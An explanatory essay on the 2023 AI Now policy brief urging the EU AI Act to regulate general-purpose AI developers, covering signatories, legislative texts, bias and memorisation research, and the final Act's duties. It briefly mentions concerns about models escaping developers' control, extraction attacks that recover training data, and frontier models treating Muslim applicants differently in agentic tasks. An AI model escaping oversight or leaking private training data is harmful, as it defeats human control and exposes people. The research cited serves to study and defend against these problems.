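# The April 2023 AI Now policy brief on general-purpose AI and the EU AI Act

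## What was the brief, who signed it, and what was it trying to change?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed it in April 2021, and lawmakers took three years to agree on it. They disagreed about, among other things, general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. The language models behind ChatGPT are the familiar example. On 13 April 2023, while lawmakers were still debating this, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) urged them not to exempt the original developers of GPAI from the law, in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*.

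The brief lists eight people as contacts. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West ran the AI Now Institute, a policy institute in New York that studies the social effects of AI and the power of the companies behind it. Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna came from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent institute that Gebru founded to study AI and its harms. The other four were Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser; Irene Solaiman, policy director of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models; Mehtab Khan of Yale's Information Society Project; and Zeerak Talat, an independent computer scientist.

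They expected the Act to set the tone for AI regulation worldwide, as the EU's data protection law had done for privacy. They wanted it to define GPAI broadly, recognise that the models carry risks of their own, regulate development as well as use, stop developers from disclaiming responsibility and avoid narrow tests. In *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, Hendrix (2023) reports Myers West as saying that discussion of the project began before ChatGPT's launch.

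In the Mozilla Foundation's announcement, Kak called for the Act to set a precedent by regulating GPAI models as "high risk", the class with the heaviest duties. This went further than the brief, which recommends duties for developers in its five points but doesn't specify a legal classification for the models.

### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the draft the authors wanted to change, assigns responsibility using three terms.

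A *provider* is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to put it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. The *intended purpose* is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. A *high-risk system* is one that is a safety component of certain regulated products, is itself such a product, or has a use listed in an annex to the law, such as hiring or credit scoring.

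The proposal places most of its obligations on providers of high-risk systems. They must manage risks over the system's whole life, meet standards for data, accuracy and security, design for human oversight, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Before selling a system, they must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements.

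This works well for a product with a specific use, such as a medical scanner, because the maker knows what it is for and can test it for that. The concept of intended purpose comes from EU product-safety law, as CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* explains. It fits badly when customers can use a model for nearly anything. If the developer names no use on the list, the model isn't high-risk, and the developer owes none of the duties above. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, gave this heavy reliance on intended purpose as an example of the proposal's shortcomings.

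The proposal's lighter transparency rules could still apply to developers of general-purpose systems. These rules covered AI that talks to people and AI that generates or manipulates images, audio or video. Gebru and colleagues were roughly right when they wrote that the Commission had "effectively exempted" GPAI developers from a range of documentation and accountability requirements.

Article 28 of the proposal supported the same conclusion by listing three cases in which someone other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties: when they market a high-risk system under their own name, when they change the intended purpose of a high-risk system already on the market, or when they substantially modify one. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counts as a provider. The brief interpreted the article as confirming that responsibility falls on whoever adapts a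 model for a high-risk use. Strictly, the last two cases cover only systems that were already high-risk, which a general-purpose model was not, but the first case and the definition of provider also place responsibility on whoever adapts the model.

### The Council's version

After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position. Negotiators from all three institutions then work out a final text in talks called a trilogue. The Council adopted its position on the AI Act, known as a general approach, on 6 December 2022.

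The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) added a title on general-purpose AI systems to the Act. It defined them as systems that the provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", such as image and speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering and translation, and that may be used in many contexts and built into many other systems. The definition included open-source systems. The brief recommended this definition as a model.

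Article 4b of the Council's text set out the duties. Bitkom's *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), a position paper from the German digital industry's trade association, reprints the article with the association's edits mixed in. A general-purpose system that *may* be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Because general-purpose systems have no specific intended purpose, the Council replaced "intended purpose" with possible high-risk use wherever the phrase appeared. The duties applied even if the provider sold only a pre-trained model and left the customer to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further for a particular task.

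None of this would have applied straight away. The Commission first had to adopt an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation, within 18 months of the AI Act entering into force. The implementing act would "specify and adapt" the requirements for GPAI after a consultation and an impact assessment. According to the Council of the EU, this would let member states keep the final say. It also meant that in April 2023 nobody knew what duties GPAI developers would have.

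Article 4b did not apply if the provider had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information. Gebru and colleagues targeted this exception in their fourth point. The provider had to make the exclusion in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A provider who learned of misuse had to take proportionate steps to stop it. The exclusion also had to cover every high-risk use, so a provider could not exclude hiring, keep selling to hospitals for some other high-risk use, and still claim the exception.

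By contrast, the industry group Bitkom opposed including GPAI in the Act at all, arguing that it undermined an approach based on the risk of particular uses. It also objected to leaving the central requirements to the Commission. If the exception stayed, Bitkom wanted a looser one, under which a supplier's exclusion of high-risk uses would not count if the supplier was promoting the system for those uses.

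### One résumé-screening tool under both texts

A small firm could take a large company's language model, fine-tune it on old job applications, and sell it to employers under its own name as a résumé-ranking tool, even if the large company never advertised the model for hiring.

Under the Commission's text, the small firm is the provider of a high-risk system and must meet all the obligations described above. For hiring tools, it could do the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It must then register the tool, attach the CE mark that goes on products meeting EU rules, and fix or withdraw the tool if it turns out not to comply. Breaching the data requirements could cost the firm up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for AI practices that the Act bans. Those requirements cover training data, most of which the firm did not collect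 and usually cannot see.

Under the proposal, the employers are "users", who must follow the instructions, monitor the tool's performance, keep its logs and report serious incidents. The large company has no high-risk duties. Under a recital in the proposal's non-binding preamble, suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with providers "as appropriate". If the small firm asks for details of the model's training and testing, the large company can decline.

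Under the Council's text, the small firm is still the provider of the hiring tool, with the full set of duties. The large company would also have duties, because its model may be used in a high-risk system. Once the implementing act applied, the company would have to meet the adapted requirements, assess its own compliance, and keep technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. It would also have to give the small firm the information the firm needs to comply, subject to protection for trade secrets.

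If the large company adds a paragraph to its instructions prohibiting use of the model for hiring, credit scoring or any other high-risk purpose, and that exclusion holds, every duty in Article 4b disappears, including the duty to share information. The small firm is then back in the position it had under the Commission's text, and it is also using the model against the developer's instructions. If the company finds out, it must act to prevent further misuse, perhaps by cutting the firm off. It is hard to say whether the exclusion would hold. A company that sells a model for nearly any use has some reason to expect that somebody will screen résumés with it, but the article did not specify how much reason was "sufficient".

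### What was still open in April 2023

Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm's note on the Council's general approach, pointed out that negotiations could not begin until Parliament had finalised its own position. Parliament's committees had planned to vote in the first quarter of 2023, but the quarter ended without a settled text. Gebru and colleagues cited recent reports that Parliament, too, was considering duties for original GPAI providers.

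So the authors had two chances to influence the law, first in Parliament and then in the trilogue. They wanted to keep the Council's definition, delete its exception, and add duties for all GPAI developers at the development stage.

### The signatories

The brief lists 63 people, including the eight contacts, and nine institutions. The AI Now Institute wrote in its announcement that "over 50" individuals and institutions had joined the project's leaders, while the Mozilla Foundation's announcement put the number at 57. Without the contacts, the list has 64 people and institutions, which is consistent with AI Now's figure but not Mozilla's. Perhaps some people signed after Mozilla's announcement.

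Many of the signatories are critics of harms that AI already causes. They include Gebru, Hanna, Abeba Birhane (then a fellow at Mozilla) and Meredith Whittaker (AI Now's chief advisor). The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also signed, as did the law professor Frank Pasquale and several researchers on algorithmic fairness. The digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch signed as an organisation. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital-rights group, signed as an individual, but Access Now is not among the nine institutions that signed.

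Many other signatories had ties to research on extreme risks, meaning the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or escapes human control. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, David Krueger of Cambridge and Olle Häggström of Chalmers University work on these risks. Six signatories, including Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, gave their affiliation as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where such risks are a main concern. Six more were at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies both long-term AI risk and AI ethics.

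Almost no signatories came from AI developers, and none listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic as an employer. The only signatory from Hugging Face was Solaiman, who signed as an individual. Mozilla's announcement names Solaiman among the leaders, but AI Now's doesn't. One other signatory, Cyrus Hodes, listed AIGC Chain, which sounds like a business in AI-generated content. The brief therefore shows what researchers and advocates could agree on, but gives very little evidence of what the companies facing the new duties would have accepted.

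### Why the mix was unusual

Three weeks earlier, these groups had been quarrelling in public. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces the letter, which asks whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and says powerful systems should be developed only once there is confidence that their risks are manageable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that it was not asking labs to halt all AI research or people to stop using systems already on the market.

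The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March the four published a critical reply, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. It asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell, who worked at Hugging Face, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed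 campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Thirteen days after that reply, Gebru's name appeared at the top of the brief, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's appeared further down. He had signed the pause letter, and CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that he discussed the decision on the BBC.

Both of them could sign the brief because it doesn't address the question that divided them. It names harms that critics of present-day AI had long described: hate speech, biased outputs, models that leak private data, and facial recognition that misidentifies suspects. It doesn't mention extinction or loss of control. But a legal duty to examine a model before release, and to answer for the data and design choices behind it, could serve somebody worried about biased hiring as well as somebody worried about catastrophe.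 The signatures show agreement on that duty, but not on how large the risks are, whether anyone should pause training, or what an examination should look for first.

The brief also does not discuss open-source AI. Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), published the day after the brief, observed that it contains no separate considerations for models that developers release openly. In an earlier paper on GPAI, one of the Mozilla Foundation's two main recommendations was to take special account of open source. Mozilla also warned that some proposals could discourage open releases and burden community projects.

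## What did the brief argue, and how well do its arguments hold?

The brief's five points form a single argument. If a model's flaws pass into every product built on it, and only the developer can examine or repair them, then the developer should have duties, and a disclaimer or a token test shouldn't be enough to meet them. Most of this argument depends on the second point, about where the harms come from, which also has the most research supporting it.

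### A category wider than chatbots

Gebru and colleagues wanted the law to cover much more than language models. Their list included face recognition, locating objects in images, speech recognition, machine translation and generating pictures from text. It also included "complicated statistical models" that somebody could adapt to predict health risks from hospital data or to allocate welfare benefits. They cared about whether a model could serve a variety of high-risk uses, whatever the technology. They worried that lawmakers would write the rules around systems like ChatGPT, then less than five months old, and miss the models that Amazon and Microsoft were already selling through their cloud services.

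Eight days earlier, three legal scholars at German universities had criticised the definition that the brief endorsed. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) called it "significantly over-inclusive". The Council's text described systems that "may be used in a plurality of contexts", which is true of very simple algorithms too, so every basic image or speech recogniser seemed to qualify. The scholars wanted a model to count as general-purpose only if its abilities, tasks or outputs were significantly general.

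This criticism is strongest when applied to the welfare example. Boine and Rolnick describe COMPAS, software that American authorities used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. It is mainly a regression, a formula fitted to past cases, with five or six variables. A formula for allocating welfare could be much the same. The law as originally drafted could handle such a formula, because its purpose is obvious, an agency that fits one to its own records can inspect both the data and the formula, and the Commission's draft already treated systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk.

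When one company trains a face-recognition model, many customers build it into their own products, usually without being able to see the training photographs. If the model makes more mistakes on one ethnic group, those products probably will too. Language models pose the same problem, so the brief was right to cover more than chatbots. But the problem comes from many firms depending on a component they can't examine, and a model's versatility is only a rough guide to whether they do. A broad category also limits how heavy the duties can reasonably be. Requiring documentation for a speech recogniser might make sense, but the full set of high-risk duties, which Kak wanted for GPAI models, would be much harder to justify.

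### Where the harms come from

The brief's second argument is that GPAI models carry "inherent risks". They can produce hate speech, absorb biased worldviews from their training data, and reproduce private information such as phone numbers and medical documents. Gebru and colleagues wrote that these harms will carry over however a downstream firm adapts the model, and that "they can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself".

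The software industry had argued the opposite in September 2022, when ten trade associations led by the Business Software Alliance (BSA) asked the EU to leave GPAI out of the Act. According to BSA (2022), including GPAI would undo the Act's risk-based approach, impose retroactive duties on makers of low-risk AI that were "virtually impossible" to meet, hurt European open-source projects, and reduce the number of organisations adopting AI. The associations represented businesses that would have borne the costs, but independent scholars shared their main premise that risk depends on use. Hacker and colleagues gave the example of busy parents using ChatGPT to write a birthday invitation, and asked where the high risk was. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) similarly argues that harm often emerges when people interact with AI rather than during training, so for most purposes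 regulators should focus on specific tasks until there is more evidence.

This is a good argument about how much harm a flaw does, since a prejudiced sentence in a poem does less harm than a prejudiced decision about a job. But it doesn't establish whether the flaw is in the model. That is an empirical question, and the brief links to several studies on it.

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained a listed term such as "shooting" or "bomb", and 66 did. For Christians the share was 13–15%. The weapons and settings varied from story to story, so the model wasn't just repeating a few headlines. In a separate analogy test, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" 23% of the time.

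The count is crude because the list includes "shot" and "ax" and the rule accepted parts of words, so a story about two men ordering shots of vodka would count as violent. But the same rule applied to every religion, so it's hard to see how it could produce such a wide gap.

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings to reduce harmful output, and called the result InstructGPT. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the test on InstructGPT and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias. When they used common names associated with each religion instead of words like "Muslim", the rate of violent continuations was several times higher. The later ChatGPT showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, though weaker than the bias Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3.

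The problem persisted when *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tested six frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models, with 1,200 prompts. Some prompts had the model act as an agent that screened job applicants, sorted loan applications, moderated content or summarised refugee claims. In these tasks, decisions about Muslims and matched non-Muslims differed by 9 to 22 percentage points on identical evidence. The models also associated Muslims with violence 12–34% more strongly when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

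The brief also links to a study of image generators called diffusion models. These learn to remove noise from pictures, and they make a new picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tested whether such models can reproduce their training pictures. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a popular open model, and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. Different random noise should give different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training data.

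They found a little over a hundred near-copies, 58% of them photographs of a recognisable person. That is roughly one for every 3,000 captions, in a search that targeted the images most likely to leak, all of which were already public. The rate depends heavily on how the developer built the model. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 images from 1,000 captions. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images, and each of the three had appeared only once in its training data. The same attack on 10,000 unusual images in Stable Diffusion recovered none. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such attacks have relied on aids like captions or access to the training set, which an ordinary attacker may not have.

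Language models also memorise their training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models that anyone can download on 200 books. The results varied widely, but the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and 3.1 appeared to have memorised most of several books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested only 14 books on four models, but recovered *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in early 2025. These studies are good evidence that memorisation persists, but they reveal little about how often models leak personal data, partly because famous novels appear online far more often than a private person's phone number does.

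### What a downstream firm can fix

Gebru and colleagues wrote that nobody can effectively mitigate these risks at the application layer. If they mean that a downstream firm can do nothing useful, their own evidence contradicts them. When Abid and colleagues put the sentence "Muslims are hard-working" before the prompt, about 80% of the continuations were non-violent. The violent share fell from 66% to 46% across 50 positive adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. Any customer could have done this without changing the model. But it was a poor remedy, because the violent share stayed higher than for Christians and the added words changed what the text was about. After "Muslims are luxurious", for example, the stories were often about money.

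The newer results are more favourable to the brief. Mohammad and Sheikh found that existing prompt-based fixes suppress bias in simple completions but leave the gap largely intact in agents' decisions, which can deny people jobs and loans. But they also found that bias rose by 18–27% when the models retrieved news about recent conflicts, and the firm that builds an application usually controls what it retrieves. The résumé-screening firm could also delete applicants' names before passing their résumés to the model. That would remove the trigger that Hemmatian and colleagues identified, but leave other clues, such as schools and languages.

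The downstream firm is in a weaker position with memorised data. It can block anything that looks like a phone number, but it can't check outputs against training data it has never seen. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) lists three defences, all carried out by whoever trains the model: removing duplicates from the training data, using training methods that limit how much the model learns from any one example, and planting marked examples to measure leaks.

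Developers can't fully solve the problem either. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) extracted training images from newer systems, including Midjourney v4, and found that copies persist even when developers remove duplicates. A downstream firm can also create leaks by fine-tuning a model. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024), researchers recovered images used for fine-tuning, and protections applied while the model runs didn't weaken the attack when the attacker had the full model.

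Some evidence suggests that reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning can also reduce it afterward. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers reduced bias in a language model, then fine-tuned it for tasks such as detecting hate speech and predicting occupations, with no further correction. They found that this could reduce bias in the fine-tuned models. If this holds for today's much larger models, one correction by the developer could help many customers.

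I'd replace "cannot" with "can only partly". Two signatories have since moved further from the brief's wording. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This isn't a retraction, because they were writing about misuse, where a person's intentions matter, rather than bias or leaks. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, which matches the studies better than either blanket claim. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) also divide responsibility for fairness in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. Because what counts as fair depends on context, they would give providers and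 deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) separate procedures to follow instead of prescribing fair outcomes.

### Duties at the development stage

The third point is that the law should cover how a company collects, cleans and labels data, and how it designs and tests a model, as well as what customers later do with it. Gebru and colleagues gave two main reasons. Downstream firms usually can't inspect the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. And without duties at the development stage, a developer can profit from a distant application while somebody else is responsible for it. They expected developers to respond by selling unbranded models for other firms to put their own names on. They added that many products stay tied to the original developer after launch, for instance through its cloud servers.

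Hacker and colleagues thought the Council's version of such duties was nearly impossible to meet. A developer would have had to identify and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in every possible high-risk use, and test the model's performance for each. Much of this would be guesswork about products that nobody would ever build. Only companies like Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford to comply, so the law would strengthen the firms that already dominated the market.

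Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Hacker and colleagues infer from this that the developer can't manage the risks of those uses, while Gebru and colleagues infer that regulators should examine the features that carry over from the model to its uses, without waiting for those uses to appear. I think both inferences are right, because they concern different duties. A developer can't write a risk plan for every hospital and employer, but it can record where its data came from and test whether the model treats religious groups differently. The brief mostly asks for this kind of documentation and testing, though it would have been more persuasive if it had ruled out requiring risk plans for every use.

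The critics also conceded a lot. Hacker and colleagues noted that many of the Act's high-risk duties, such as those on training data and documentation, require information that downstream firms don't have. They wanted the law to compel developers to share it, with confidentiality agreements and court orders to protect trade secrets, and they were open to applying non-discrimination rules to developers directly. By the time they presented their paper at a conference in June 2023, they had added minimum standards for all large generative models to their proposals. That month, Brown (2023), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, urged policymakers to assign each duty to the appropriate actor in the supply chain and to remember that some actors have far fewer resources than others.

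The third point is complicated by open-source release, which the brief doesn't discuss. A research group that gives its model away may earn nothing from the products built on it, and its users can at least study the model itself. Brookings (2022), the American think tank, warned that the Council's approach would create legal liability for open-source GPAI and could further concentrate power in large technology companies. CEPS (2022), a think tank in Brussels, recommended an explicit exemption for free and open-source AI systems. But anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it, so the developer's choices during training matter more.

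### Disclaimers and privacy notices

The brief's fourth argument is against the Council's exception for developers who exclude all high-risk uses in their instructions. Gebru and colleagues compared it to "notice and consent" in privacy law, where a company publishes a notice about how it will use people's data and the law treats a customer's click on "agree" as an informed choice. Hardly anyone reads these notices, and Gebru and colleagues observed that they usually fail to tell users what happens to their data. The company protects itself without changing what it does. A disclaimer buried in a model's documentation could similarly reduce the developer's duties while leaving the model as biased as before.

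The analogy between disclaimers and privacy notices is imperfect. The reader of a disclaimer is normally a business, which can easily understand "do not use this for hiring." But disclaimers are worse than privacy notices in another respect, because a privacy notice at least reaches the person whose data is at stake, while a job applicant rejected by a résumé tool never sees the terms of the underlying model.

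The loophole may also have been smaller than it looked. Since the exclusion had to be in good faith, Hacker and colleagues thought that developers of large models would generally be unable to use it, because they would have to know that somebody was likely to use the model to summarise medical files or rate job applications. They therefore feared that developers would escape none of the duties, the opposite of the brief's concern. Either way, the brief's claim that a disclaimer would "effectively pass on all liability" was an exaggeration, because the exception covered only duties under the AI Act. Data-protection and non-discrimination law would have continued to apply.

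There are decent reasons to let developers forbid some uses. CEPS wanted the Act to discourage firms from building high-risk systems on GPAI they can access only through the developer's servers, because those firms can't fully observe or control what they are selling. A developer that bans hiring tools and cuts off customers who ignore the ban reduces risk. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that industry groups asked in September that developers be allowed to prohibit high-risk uses. The brief's best answer is that bias and leaks affect the permitted uses too, so the model still needs checking even if some uses are banned.

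### Scrutiny without a fixed test

In their last point, Gebru and colleagues asked for rigorous scrutiny of GPAI before release, but warned lawmakers not to write narrow tests into the law. They linked *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues, including Hanna, one of the brief's contacts. Benchmarks combine test data with a score so that researchers can compare models. Raji and colleagues criticise their construct validity, meaning whether they measure what people take them to measure.

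Raji and colleagues examine two well-known benchmarks, ImageNet and GLUE. Researchers treated ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, as a test of general visual ability. Yet 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, and its creators took the categories almost unchanged from a dictionary-like database made for another purpose. GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", covers only English. Its creators gathered about 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and chose among them partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Average scores are also a problem, because different tasks need different levels of accuracy. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

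Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using benchmarks, but only for specific, well-defined tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommended audits, adversarial tests (designed to find failures), and results broken down by group. Researchers still cite the paper, including in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026).

The research on anti-Muslim bias supports the brief's warning better than anything in the brief. If the EU had adopted the "Two Muslims walked into a" prompt as its official test in 2021, InstructGPT would have done well on it, and Hemmatian and colleagues would still have uncovered the bias just by using names. In 2026 a company could pass the test by adding a prompt that fixes simple completions, then sell a hiring agent that still treats Muslim applicants differently.

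A developer has to know what the law requires. The brief recommends documentation of data and models, tests for many kinds of bias across different groups and countries, and wide consultation that includes civil society. But it doesn't say how much bias is too much, who decides, or whether a bad result should stop a release. A developer could run every recommended test, find a 20-point gap between groups in hiring decisions, publish the number and launch the model anyway. Vague duties can also become the checkbox exercise that the authors wanted to avoid, because they let the developer decide what counts as compliance.

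Lawmakers could avoid some of this by setting a few minimum tests, updating them often, and giving an independent body the power to investigate further and block a release. The brief doesn't rule this out. It was right that there was no settled way to evaluate models in 2023, but a regulator would still have had to decide which ones could be sold.

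## What does the AI Act now require of developers of general-purpose models?

The adopted AI Act regulates the original developers of GPAI. Every provider of a GPAI model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, and providers of the most capable models must also look for and reduce large-scale risks. Lawmakers took nearly eight months after the brief to agree on this. Near the end of the negotiations, three of the largest member states tried to keep binding duties for models out of the law.

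### From April 2023 to the final text

The press covered the brief as a call for wider rules. NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*, a CNBC report, quoted Mehtab Khan's complaint that simple high-risk and low-risk labels don't capture the technology's "dynamism".

Four days later, on 17 April, 12 members of the European Parliament published their own open letter. The signatories included Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act. According to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023), they promised to include rules for powerful general-purpose AI in the AI Act and asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to hold a global summit.

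Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. It covered "foundation models", which developers train on broad data at scale, design for general output, and can adapt to many distinct tasks. According to CMS Law-Now's *AI Act*, a law firm's note, providers would have had to manage risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before releasing a model. They would also have had to check their data for bias, run a quality management system, and register the model in an EU database. Makers of generative models would also have had to take precautions against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. All these rules would have applied to open-source models too.

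In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany hoped that their own young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, would compete with American ones.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that applied some of the requirements on Parliament's list more widely than others. GPAI providers generally must document their models and summarize their training data, but only providers of the most capable models must manage risks. The three governments got a Code of Practice, but one backed by law and fines. Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in spring 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

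### Did the brief make a difference?

The brief came before the MEPs' letter and Parliament's text, but that doesn't show it caused either. The Council had already proposed duties for GPAI developers, and Parliament was reportedly considering them too. The MEPs were responding to the pause letter rather than the brief. They wrote that they shared "some of the concerns expressed in this letter" but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

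Parliament's text also differs from the brief on two points where the brief's influence would have been easy to see. The brief had asked for a broad definition, but Parliament excluded simple multi-purpose systems. Kak had called for a "high risk" classification, but Parliament explained in a recital that the new duties were not meant to put all foundation models in that class. Parliament's requirement for checks on data and design before release does match the brief closely, but Hacker and colleagues, among many others, were discussing similar duties that spring.

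ChatGPT is the obvious rival explanation. Myers West partly accepted it, telling CNBC that attention to generative AI "gave this clause greater visibility", though she added that many other kinds of AI would have received the same exemption. ChatGPT did not bring GPAI into the debate, because ten trade associations were already lobbying against GPAI duties two months before its launch. But it explains the hurry in Parliament, and the special duties for generative models are hard to imagine without it.

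An account from a negotiator, or an amendment that borrowed the brief's wording, would be much better evidence of the brief's influence than its timing. On the evidence here, the brief supported a change that was already under way, but how much it contributed is unknown.

One signatory, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the Act's Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise on GPAI and can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss models escaping their developers' control. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked on AI risk for years, so his appointment reveals little about the brief.

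### What every provider owes

European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, contains four basic duties.

The first is technical documentation. According to European Commission guidance, this covers the model's architecture, training and testing, data, computing power and energy use. The documentation isn't public, but the provider must keep it up to date and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers.

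Providers must also prepare documentation for downstream firms and make it available without waiting for a request. The documentation must describe the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. It must also enable a downstream firm to understand the model's limits and meet its own duties under the Act. Under the 2021 draft, the large company in the résumé-screening example could decline to answer the small firm's questions. Now it must answer them, subject to protection for trade secrets, though the small firm still won't see the training data itself.

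The other two duties concern training content. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets companies mine works for data unless the owner has reserved that right. The policy must include a way to detect and respect such reservations. The provider must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using the AI Office's template. In addition, providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

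As in the 2021 draft, the provider is whoever puts the product on the market under their own name, and offering a model through an app or a cloud service counts as putting it on the market. A firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model normally doesn't become a GPAI provider. Under the Commission's guidance, it becomes one if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model, and even then it only has to document its own changes. The résumé firm, training on old applications, would use far less compute than that.

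Open-source developers are partly exempt. They don't have to prepare either kind of documentation or appoint a representative if their licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and they publish its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its architecture and information on its use. The Commission adds that they may not charge for the model. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

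The reasoning is that an open model is already transparent. Anyone can test its weights for bias, but nobody can tell from them where the training text came from or how the developer filtered it. The documentation for downstream firms would have covered this. The public summary makes up for some of the loss, if developers publish a decent one.

### The 10^25 threshold

The heavier duties apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to define, the Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

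A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on roughly 15 trillion. That comes to about 6 × 10^24, a little below the threshold.

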